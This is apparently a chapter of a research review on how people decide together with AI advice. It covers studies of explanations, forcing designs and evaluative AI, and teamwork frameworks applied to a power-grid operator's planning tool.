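The most detailed recent test of explanations concerns skin diseases. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every image both with and without help from an AI, which got ten of the 12 right.

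Each participant saw one of four kinds of help. One group got only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others also got a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Overall, the AI's help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group:

| Shown with the AI's answer | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
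|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of help that did the most good when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with confidence alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the two effects stayed the same, written explanations would do net harm once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

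Explanations did not make these people worse at the task, but they did make them more likely to follow a fairly accurate AI. The participants could have matched its accuracy by agreeing with it every time. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, but missing a melanoma is the more dangerous mistake.

The explanations misled people even though Xu and colleagues found few false clinical signs in them, but many references to criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves did not match. This is a recognised warning sign, but people without training could not judge how much weight to give it. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that those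 who performed worst without the AI deferred to it most.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image, choosing among hundreds of skin diseases. The AI was right in about four out of five cases. Wrong advice did not reduce the physicians' accuracy, even with a convincing explanation. But they gained most when they saw only the AI's prediction, and written explanations helped them least.

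In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced person "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". A comparison with 320 medical students supports this, because they were more likely than the physicians to follow the AI's mistakes on the same task.

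The physicians' resilience is less impressive than it sounds, however. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so bad advice could rarely turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. The AI raised that figure by only 21.5 points, to about a third, although its own predictions were right far more often. The physicians seem to have resisted the AI's errors but also relied on it too little.

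The timing of the AI's answer also mattered. Half of the participants decided before seeing it, and the other half saw it first. When the answer was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen it first. Columbia DBMI reports that written explanations made the physicians who saw the answer first especially deferential.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, obtained the most encouraging result for explanations. They gave 101 US radiologists, with 13.6 years of medical experience on average, 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two scans, and the radiologists had to name the disease in their own words. One group worked alone. Three others received advice from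 GPT-4, a language model already old by then, in different formats:

- **Standard answer:** one diagnosis, with a very brief rationale or none.
- **Differential diagnosis:** the five likeliest diseases in order, each with a short justification.
- **Step-by-step explanation:** one diagnosis, with the reasoning that led to it.

Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations from an AI were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a standard answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those who received a differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists identify the AI's errors.

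Other results from the experiment make this conclusion doubtful. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% in the standard format, a difference of one case in 20, so some of the 7.2 points may reflect better advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all formats were right or all were wrong, although this also removed the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

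When the AI's diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, the radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with a step-by-step explanation and 30.6% with a standard answer. If the steps had helped them notice the AI's errors, the first figure should have been clearly lower. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained mistakes, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis without paying much attention to the argument for it. These figures rest on very few cases, since GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format.

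Ranked lists did worst, with radiologists following a wrong first choice in 63–80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diseases looks complete and discourages people from considering others. If so, the same could happen to a grid operator choosing from 20 or 30 plans, even though the plans are meant to widen the choice.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning.

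### Why the two studies differ

The radiologists had expertise that the lay people in the skin experiment lacked, but that difference can't account for all the results, because the primary care physicians were also experts and did best without any explanation. However, they were working outside their speciality on a task they found extremely hard, and a doctor who can't identify a rash may not be able to judge whether an argument about it is sound.

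The radiologists also had more evidence to check the argument against. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye, masses in her liver and damage to her spine. GPT-4's explanation listed these findings and connected them to a cancer that had started in the eye and spread. A radiologist can compare each finding with the case description or the scan, and knows whether such cancers spread to the liver. The skin explanations relied on features such as asymmetry, which are matters of degree, so two people can look at the same mole and disagree about whether its halves match.

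The explanations also had different origins. For the radiologists, GPT-4 produced each diagnosis together with its explanation. In the skin experiments, one model classified the image and a separate language model then wrote a justification, whether the classification was right or wrong. That justification could not report how the first model had reached its answer, so it served as an argument for that answer. Reasoning that a model writes along with its answer may still misrepresent how the model reached that answer, but it can at least influence it.

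The skin study isolates the effect of explanations better than the radiology study. Xu and colleagues kept the AI's predictions the same and changed only what accompanied them, while Spitzer and colleagues changed the advice along with the format and compared groups of only 23 to 30 radiologists. The radiology results are good evidence that asking this model for step-by-step reasoning improved how radiologists and the AI performed together, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning made radiologists better at judging the AI.

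### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations fail because they don't make this possible. People can rarely tell whether a model's answer is correct from knowing which words or pixels influenced it.

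This works best for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A path through a maze takes time to find, but anyone can follow it once it is drawn. Grid plans can be like this. If the assistant explains that a new layout keeps every line within its limit after any single failure, and names the line that comes closest to its limit, the operator can test that case in the simulator. If it explains instead that it recommended the layout because of forecasts for two solar parks, the operator learns what to worry about but can't tell whether the forecasts are right.

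In the 1,000 cases, a checkable explanation could leave *a* at 0.90 and raise *b* from 0.50 to 0.80. The pair would then get 932 right (740 + 144 + 48), compared with 914 without explanations and 898 with persuasive ones.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment on explanations that show which features of a case influenced the model. They concluded that these explanations help only where people easily know the answer themselves, and might even increase over-reliance on the hardest decisions. This limits their usefulness in practice, because people who easily know the answer have the least need for an AI.

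If a simulator can confirm a plan, the software can run the simulator itself and discard any plan that fails before the operator sees it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* favours this general direction and describes verification as a more dependable basis for trust than explanation. The operator would then concentrate on what the simulator doesn't contain, such as the late repair they heard about by phone. A list of the plan's assumptions, including which lines are in service, would be most useful for this.

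### The argument that oversight requires explanations

Some philosophers reject the demand for explanations altogether. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out their case before opposing it. They argue that medicine has long used treatments without anyone knowing why they work, and that doctors are often poor at explaining their own decisions, so it seems unfair to hold AI to a higher standard. If a more explainable system is also less accurate, using it will harm patients. Developers can also detect discrimination without explanations, by comparing the system's results for different groups.

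Buijsman replies that this argument wrongly assumes the final decision will be as accurate as the AI. The person making the decision may rely on the AI too little or too much. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was 86% accurate, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate AI spent less time on the task, clicked less and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

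These experiments show convincingly that an accurate AI is not enough, but not that explanations would have fixed the problem. The recruiters with the better AI had stopped making an effort, and a fluent explanation might have given them another reason not to try. Buijsman accepts that the explanations available today generally fall short of what good oversight requires.

Accountability is a stronger argument for explanations. When a decision goes wrong, an organisation has to find out what to change, normally by asking for the reasons behind the decision. Someone who wants to contest a decision also needs to know what it was based on. Accuracy statistics do not help here because they show how often a system is right, not why it failed in a particular case.

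Buijsman concludes from this that people must be able to explain the final *decision*, which they can sometimes do without being able to explain the AI. This requirement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A grid operator who has tested a switching plan can justify it by the simulated flows, the N-1 rule and the priority given to a hospital's supply, without referring to how the program found the plan. Buijsman therefore advises against having the AI effectively decide while a person checks the output, and favours designing the work so that the AI has other roles.

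The operator can explain why the chosen plan was acceptable, but may not be able to explain why the tool never displayed a better one. If an investigation later finds that an obvious remedy was missing from the list, the organisation will need an explanation of the tool after all. It can get this from logs and tests after the event, when nobody is waiting for a decision.

### What survives of "necessary but not sufficient"

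In Bansal's study, human-AI pairs were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone when people saw only a confidence score with the AI's answer, and the primary care physicians improved most without explanations. Waefler and Schmid's view that explainability is a prerequisite for deciding together with an AI is therefore too strong as a claim about accuracy. People can judge an answer without an explanation by testing it, comparing it with their own, or knowing how often the AI has been right in similar cases.

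The claim that explanations are necessary is better supported for the other tasks. A pathologist who takes responsibility for a diagnosis has to be able to give reasons for it, and developers can repair a fault more easily when they know what caused it. But both need different explanations from the one on the operator's screen. The pathologist may supply the reasons, and developers may find the cause of a fault only by examining many cases.

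The evidence that explanations are not sufficient is much stronger. Waefler and Schmid expected explanations to fall short unless people had expertise, motivation and a suitable task. The skin experiment shows that an explanation can also lead people to answer wrongly when they would have been right without it. Whether better task design would prevent this is largely untested, because most of these experiments gave people a fixed role, unrelated cases and nobody else to ask.

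## Designing the person's role and the AI's form of help

Accepting or rejecting an AI's answer is only one of the jobs an organisation can give a person, and it is hard to do well. GridOptions compares far more network layouts than an operator could check by hand. An operator with five minutes to approve a plan must either find another way to judge it or trust it. A clearer screen makes the plan easier to read but doesn't give the operator more time or knowledge.

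In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should decide what the person will do before designing any interface. In their view, people cannot supervise an AI that processes more data than they can review and uses a model they don't understand, and no interface can fix this. Progress in AI makes supervision even harder, because a stronger language model's fabrications are easier to miss.

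Zinsli and colleagues go too far in concluding that people are unsuited to evaluating AI recommendations and bearing responsibility for them. An operator who has heard about a late repair can reject a plan without reviewing any of the program's data. But the operator can do this only if the job keeps them in touch with the repair crews, and a badly designed role could cut that contact.

### A method in three steps

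Zinsli and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictitious heating, ventilation and air conditioning company. Its staff spend a great deal of time preparing quotations, and they don't use old ones because there are too many to read. The company hopes that AI will help. An invented example can't show that the method works, and the method is still being evaluated in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic.

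**Step 1: analyse the task as people do it.** A team of experienced staff, human factors specialists and AI experts observes and interviews the people who do the work, since practice may differ from the written procedure. The team asks what the task is for, which subtasks it needs, how people carry them out and who else in the organisation takes part. It also collects whatever information the later ratings will require. For the heating company, two of the subtasks look like this:

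| | Analysing project data | Planning the system |
|---|---|---|
| Work today | Collect data on the building and on earlier projects, look for patterns and risks, define the requirements | Develop several possible systems, choose one, check that it is feasible |
| Knowledge used | The project's scope and constraints, and what the data imply for planning | Experience of how systems behave and where earlier plans went wrong |
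| Sources of learning | Old projects, feedback from colleagues and customers | Project data, long-term performance, colleagues' reviews, installation work |
| Colleagues' part | Provide information | Review technical feasibility |

**Step 2: design and assess the roles.** For each subtask, the team lists AI functions that would support a person and AI functions that would replace one. Having to fill in both rows makes the team think about more than automation. The team then writes down what the person would do if the company introduced each function, and rates the resulting role. Zinsli and colleagues provide a scale for knowledge and learning:

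| Rating | Knowledge | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The person rarely applies the knowledge the subtask requires | The person gains very little concrete experience |
| Medium | The person applies it occasionally and at irregular intervals | The person gains experience and may form new ideas, but rarely tests them |
| High | The person applies it continuously | The person gains experience, reflects on it and can test improvements in practice |

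If a role rates badly, the team changes the AI functions and rates the role again. In the example, the first proposal has the AI analyse the project data and write the requirements, which a person then reviews. That person would gradually lose the knowledge needed for the review. They would also get worse at planning, which draws on the same knowledge.

The proposal for planning is better. The person develops several systems and states what they expect of each. The AI lists the advantages and disadvantages, and the person then chooses one system and checks whether it is feasible. The person keeps using their own knowledge and may learn from the AI's evidence.

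**Step 3 is to design the collaboration.** The team sketches the interface only at this step, as a storyboard with one frame for each subtask. For planning, the person types a hypothesis into a text field and the AI returns a table of evidence for and against it. The team assesses this design too, and revises it until satisfied.

In the finished storyboard, the AI does not help analyse project data. This protects people's knowledge but leaves the old quotations unread, which was part of the problem the company wanted to solve. A supporting function might have served both aims. For example, the AI could find the five most similar quotations and leave a person to read them and write the requirements. The method allows other criteria, so a team should probably rate time and accuracy as well as knowledge and learning.

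The scale is also more useful for single subtasks than for whole jobs. Choosing among plans would rate high on knowledge, because a GridOptions operator doing it uses their judgement of priorities all the time. Devising a new layout would rate low, because the same operator rarely has to do it.

### Forms of help other than a recommendation

By the time an AI gives a recommendation, it has already gathered the facts and compared the options, so the person starts from the answer and reasons backward to see whether the facts fit it. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call "decision support" a misnomer for tools that give doctors ready-made conclusions. They point out that a recovering patient and a worsening one can have identical measurements at one moment, and so receive the same prediction. Doctors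 follow how an illness changes over time, but few tools help them do that.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The AI may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. The person picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. For example, a grid operator with an overloaded line might ask about switching at a particular substation. The tool could show that this would relieve the line, but would leave a neighbouring line close to its limit and interfere with tomorrow's maintenance.

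Other tools help with one difficult step and leave the judgement to the person. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) describes a pathology tool that points the pathologist to regions that might contain a tumour, without showing the model's prediction for them. Its developers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the flagged regions can be fairly sure, without searching the rest of the slide, that it is clear too.

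*The supportive AI framework* (Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger, 2025) generalises this approach. The three researchers want AI to help people decide, learn, trust and stay motivated. Their framework draws on theories of how experts decide in real situations and how people learn from experience, but it is still a concept and has not yet been tested in an experiment. All three also worked with Mussi and colleagues, whose list of ways to make an AI transparent includes exploration, prompting reflection and mirroring a person's habits.

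With *exploration*, the operator changes a condition, such as ruling out one substation, and sees what happens. A tool that *prompts reflection* might have the operator consider what would make the chosen plan fail. But *ReflectEd* (2025), a study of AI-assisted learning, warns that reflection is hard to support in real work when it becomes effortful, repetitive or disconnected from the task.

*Mirroring* could show an operator that they chose redispatch for eight of their last ten overloads, including some that switching would have solved. *Attune* (2026) describes a related tool that helps robot operators understand their own patterns of attention. The tool's suggestions seemed to save operators effort when they matched what the operators remembered, but gave them more to check when they didn't. Repeated use could build a detailed profile of each operator, which an employer might use for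 other purposes.

### Recommendations and continuous support in the cockpit

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare forms of help with professionals on a realistic task. When a flight cannot reach its destination, the pilots must choose another airport. Zhang and colleagues put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with a tablet that listed the surrounding airports, and gave eight pilots each version of the tool:

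- **Basic table:** runway, weather, fuel and flight time for each airport, available only once an emergency had begun.
- **Recommendations:** the same table, with up to three recommended airports.
- **Continuous support:** the table throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway highlighted, but no recommendations.
- **Both:** continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

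The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It used so many criteria that pilots would find it hard to see why an airport ranked first.

One scenario tested over-reliance on the tool. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the tool first recommended Hanover. Hanover looked good on everything in the table, but the tool had no traffic data, so it could not account for other Hamburg flights diverting there too. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up.

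| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The pilots who had no AI help did best, and only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group with the basic table. The two pilots in the recommendations-alone group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and reasoned for themselves. But with eight pilots per group, the difference between six pilots missing the traffic and four could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that continuous support causes less over-reliance than recommendations.

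Continuous support also seems to have biased pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the basic table dismissed the wetness with a short comment or none. Many who saw the red marks also considered the runways safe but found the marks hard to ignore. A highlight can therefore steer people almost as a recommendation does.

After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the basic table, although the smallest gain fell just short of statistical significance. Pilots given only recommendations were never significantly faster than those given continuous support, because they had to stop and check the recommendations.

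In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, a difference that again fell just short of statistical significance. Many of them had used the quiet part of the flight to plan where they would go if something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. This preparation helped less after the engine failure, which kept pilots busy for several minutes while the aircraft flew on. It also helped little when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

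Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the tool's greatest benefit was the quick overview of information they now collect from several places. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All accepted the highlights, and one spoke of feeling "that I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". Only three wondered why the tool had recommended a particular airport, whereas 17 wanted to know what it took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach.

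Each pilot flew alone, although real cockpits have two pilots. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a tool would change the conversation between captain and first officer.

### Two tests of evaluative AI

Two experiments on evaluative AI gave opposite results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. The researchers had picked the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

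When people didn't see the AI's prediction, they agreed with its wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 74% when they saw it. They also disagreed with its correct answers slightly more often, in 24% of cases instead of 18%. They were better at judging how likely each price was, and they took no longer.

Whether hiding the prediction helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Hiding it reduced agreement by about 21 in every 100 wrong predictions and about 7 in every 100 correct ones. If those rates stayed the same, hiding the prediction would lead to fewer correct answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then found the right price. Many AI systems are more accurate than that.

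Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate whether each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool. People in the evaluative group could use two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were the least accurate of the five groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. They took about 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for people working alone or with only a recommendation, and reported no greater workload.

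Only 63% of the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence every time. When describing how they had decided, people in the group mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. So the design did not achieve its purpose of getting people to think harder about the cases.

The two tests differed in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues used an AI that was often wrong, which rewards people for resisting it, and they showed some evidence from the start. But neither experiment tested Miller's idea fairly, because both gave lay people unfamiliar tasks. Miller had in mind important, infrequent decisions for which people would normally have their own hypotheses.

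### Answering before the AI does

A smaller change is to keep the recommendation but have the person answer before seeing it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. Researchers call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known early test of changing when people see an AI's advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

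When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing designs followed its suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately. They picked the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for those shown the suggestion immediately and 49% for people with no AI. Across all the questions, the forcing designs did not significantly change accuracy (57% against 56%), so they must have lowered it by roughly five percentage points on the questions where the AI was right.

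Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not show that answering first is best. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI most also tended to do worst when it was wrong, so an organisation may be wrong to buy the tool its staff enjoy most.

Later results are mixed. In the skin experiments described earlier, people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its answer first. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that, given enough time, people who worked alone before getting access to a language model best preserved the quality of their essays. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence,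 especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Showing people a full explanation sometimes helps more than withholding part of it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts, with a suggested solution on the screen. Giving them part of the explanation reduced over-reliance, but giving them all of it worked better. A complete path through a network is easy to check.

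Answering first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's correct answer, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

### The people around the pair

Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and an AI disagree, a second person should decide, instead of the first person reconsidering. The first person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, the second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. In a simulation that recombined more than 41,000 existing judgements, this method was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

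The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to abandon their own answer. But they rejected a wrong AI only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. With these rates, the 1,000 grid cases used earlier would come out like this:

- **AI advice:** 740 + 160 × 0.34 + 60 × 0.80 = 842 correct answers
- **Second person:** 740 + 160 × 0.71 + 60 × 0.47 = 882 correct answers

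The colleague adds 40 correct answers by judging 220 cases. The AI alone would still get 900 right, so this arrangement is useful mainly where an organisation needs people to decide anyway. The benefit also depends on the colleague's skill. Compared with receiving AI advice, weak performers scored 17 points higher when the second person was a strong performer, but slightly lower when the second person was also weak. A control room could therefore reserve its senior operators for disagreements.

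The colleague's judgement has to be independent. One pilot in the cockpit experiment said that a captain should not announce a favourite airport, because the first officer will then just agree. The same can happen to a colleague who sees the AI's plan and the first operator's approval before forming their own judgement.

The person's role also affects shift handovers. If the shift changes at 14:00 and the line is still due to disconnect at 14:40, the incoming operator needs to know that the deadline for redispatch has passed, which plans the outgoing operator rejected and why, and which forecast to watch. An outgoing operator who worked through the options can explain this, but one who only approved a recommendation can pass on little beyond what is on the screen. The tool should therefore at least record the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them.

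Informal advice is easy to lose because nobody lists it as a task. At TenneT, regular operators hand the harder overloads to a senior colleague. If a tool always offers an answer, the regular operators may stop asking, and the senior operator will no longer hear what puzzles them. The first step of Zinsli's method records such contacts, so a design team can see when an AI function would end them.

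AI can also support these conversations. *AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (2025) describes a coaching system that points out risks to new entrepreneurs and prompts them to reflect before they meet a mentor. The mentor can inspect and change the system's logic. In a field deployment, the system appeared to make collaboration between mentors and entrepreneurs more purposeful.

### Slower and more expensive?

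A manager could object that all this takes too much staff time. Kornowicz's evaluative group took a quarter longer than people working alone, with no measurable gain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians spent longer with patients when they used AI Consult, a tool that flags points for them to resolve. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising the AI. In Berger's datasets, a second person brought in for every disagreement would have had to judge 22–49% of the cases.

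The objection is right about many routine decisions, which an organisation can leave to the AI alone. Having someone quickly approve the AI's answers is a poor compromise, because it still takes their time and corrects few errors.

When a person has to decide, a recommendation may not save time, because checking it also takes work. The pilots were no slower with continuous support than with recommendations, and those who had both did some of their thinking before the emergency. Clinicians may also find the extra time worthwhile. All 36 AI Consult users who answered a survey said it improved care, although more than a third of users did not respond.

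Organisations can also reserve the slower way of working for the cases that need it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models an AI that is right 80% of the time. If a free and perfect warning flagged the other 20%, people could work independently on those cases alone, with a fifth of the effort and no loss of learning. Real warnings are far from perfect, and the most dangerous errors are those an AI makes with high confidence. On the grid, however, some useful warnings need no AI. An operator could work out a plan before seeing the tool's whenever maintenance data are missing, the forecast has just changed or a mistake could cut off a hospital, and otherwise choose from the tool's list.

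## Working out what each partner needs from the other

An operator with a well-chosen role can still fail because the operator or the AI lacks something it needs from the other. For example, an operator choosing among an assistant's plans needs to know which lines the assistant assumed were in service. If one of those lines is still under repair, the operator needs to tell the assistant.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out such needs in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, a short paper that many later methods build on. They began with how people coordinate and asked what a machine would have to do to take part. They based their argument on earlier research and field observation, and reported no experiment.

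### Four requirements and ten challenges

People who work together have a usually unspoken agreement to do so, which Klein and colleagues call the *Basic Compact*. Each party puts effort into coordinating, sometimes gives up a short-term goal of its own for the common one, and warns the others before dropping out. For example, drivers who turn on their hazard lights while rushing someone to hospital are warning other drivers not to count on them to behave normally.

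The other three requirements are mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground, which the parties have to keep repairing as the situation develops.

Klein and colleagues then describe ten challenges for machines, which fall into five groups. Because the requirements are mutual, people have to supply something in each group too:

| Challenges | What the operator needs from the assistant | What the assistant needs from the operator |
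|---|---|---|
| **Commitment:** keeping to the Basic Compact | A warning before it becomes unable to do its part | A signal that the operator has dropped its plan and is working by hand |
| **Being understandable:** predictability, showing status and intentions | Its current state and its next step | A record of actions the operator has arranged by phone |
| **Understanding the partner:** modelling people's intentions, interpreting their signals | Some recognition that the operator is busy or stuck | Signals that software can interpret, such as a "not now" button |
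| **Changing course:** directability, negotiating goals, planning together | Plans that the operator can alter partway through | New goals and limits, and corrections when a plan is wrong |
| **Keeping coordination affordable:** managing attention, controlling costs | Interruptions only for things that matter | Answers to the few questions it has to ask |

Designers can easily neglect the right-hand column. Operators automatically tell colleagues about a late repair, but may have no habit of telling the software, or no way to. In the cockpit experiment, a pilot who thought of the traffic at Hanover could only ignore the tool's recommendation. If the tool could have accepted that information, it could have reranked the remaining airports.

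Some of the challenges conflict. Software that adapts to an operator's habits becomes harder for that operator to predict, and every extra signal takes some of the operator's attention. Klein and colleagues point out that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. But without any signal, a machine can mask a growing problem by compensating for it. An autopilot may compensate for ice on a wing until it can correct no further, and then hand over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. Similarly, an assistant that kept relieving overloads with small switching moves could use up a region's easy remedies before the operator noticed.

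### What has changed since 2004

Klein and colleagues thought that no machine of their time or the near future could fully enter into the kind of agreement people have with each other. They expected future machines to take part, at best, as a small child or novice might, taking language literally and missing most nuance.

This has changed most in language. An operator can now write "the crew is running late, so keep that line out until four", and a language model can ask which line the operator means and turn the sentence into a constraint for a planning program. Software can therefore interpret many more of people's signals, and people can redirect it without learning special commands. The gains from conversation in Riedl and Weidmann's experiments suggest that this matters.

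GridOptions is a search program, so it lacks these abilities on its own. A language model in front of it could supply them, but could also misread the name of a substation. The screen should therefore show the constraint the software recorded, so the operator can correct it.

Whether AI can negotiate goals with people is harder to judge. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 experiments on "human-AI teaming" from before April 2025 and found none that involved negotiation. They counted as negotiation only cases in which the parties hold conflicting aims, and put joint planning in another category. This shows that researchers have neglected the question, but it doesn't show that current models would fail at negotiation.

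AI may have become harder to predict. A program with fixed rules gives the same response to the same input, but a language model may respond differently when a request is reworded, and its next version may behave differently again. A model can also write "I will tell you if the forecast changes" even if its designers haven't built the software needed to keep checking the forecast and send the message.

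Machines also fail without warning. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) argues that automation cannot reliably detect when its picture of the world is wrong. For example, a self-driving car with mud on its sensors may register obstacles on a clear road. The paper concludes that the display must show the machine's interpretation next to other information about the world, so that people can spot the mismatch.

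### Why a level of autonomy is not enough

Designers often begin by choosing how much a machine should do by itself. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that this choice leaves out most of what designers need to decide. Two of these researchers had also worked on the ten challenges.

Suppose the grid company let GridOptions carry out its own switching. The operator would no longer have to work through the steps, but would still need to know which switch was about to move in order to warn the crew beside it. The software would need the crew's location. Greater autonomy would change what the operator and the software need from each other and make some of those needs more urgent.

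Johnson and colleagues therefore start from *interdependence*. A dependency is *hard* if one party cannot do its part without the other, and *soft*, or optional, if it could manage alone but would do better with help. Optional help is easy to leave out because the system normally works without it, but it often gives people a second way to succeed when the usual one fails.

Examining a single dependency shows why partners need observability, predictability and directability. An operator who relies on the assistant to recalculate a plan must be able to see whether the calculation is running and what data it is using. The operator must also be able to predict when it will finish in order to decide whether to wait. If the line trips in the meantime, the operator must be able to stop the calculation or give the assistant a new problem.

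Likewise, if the assistant relies on the operator to report late repairs, it needs a record of what the operator has reported, a rule for when to expect an update, and a way to ask for one that is missing.

An explanation of a finished plan helps with observability. It is much less useful for helping the operator anticipate what the assistant will do next, and it doesn't help the operator change what the assistant will do.

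### Analysing the overloaded line

Johnson and colleagues turn this idea into a table, which a design team fills in before building anything. The steps are:

1. Divide the task into subtasks, and write down the capacities each one requires, such as information, skill or authority.
2. Rate how well each party could perform each subtask: fully, fully but not always reliably, only with help, or not at all.
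3. Rate what the others could add: help that the performer cannot do without, help that makes the result more reliable, help that saves time, or none.
4. Find the dependencies. A performer who needs help has a hard dependency on whoever can give it. A performer who can manage alone but would benefit from help has an optional one. If nobody can do a subtask, the team has found a gap in the design.
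5. For each dependency worth supporting, write down what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.

For the overloaded line, a simplified version might look like this:

| Subtask | Capacity required | Assistant | Operator | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the coming overload | Forecasting the load on each line | Can, not always reliably | Can, not always reliably | Optional, in both directions |
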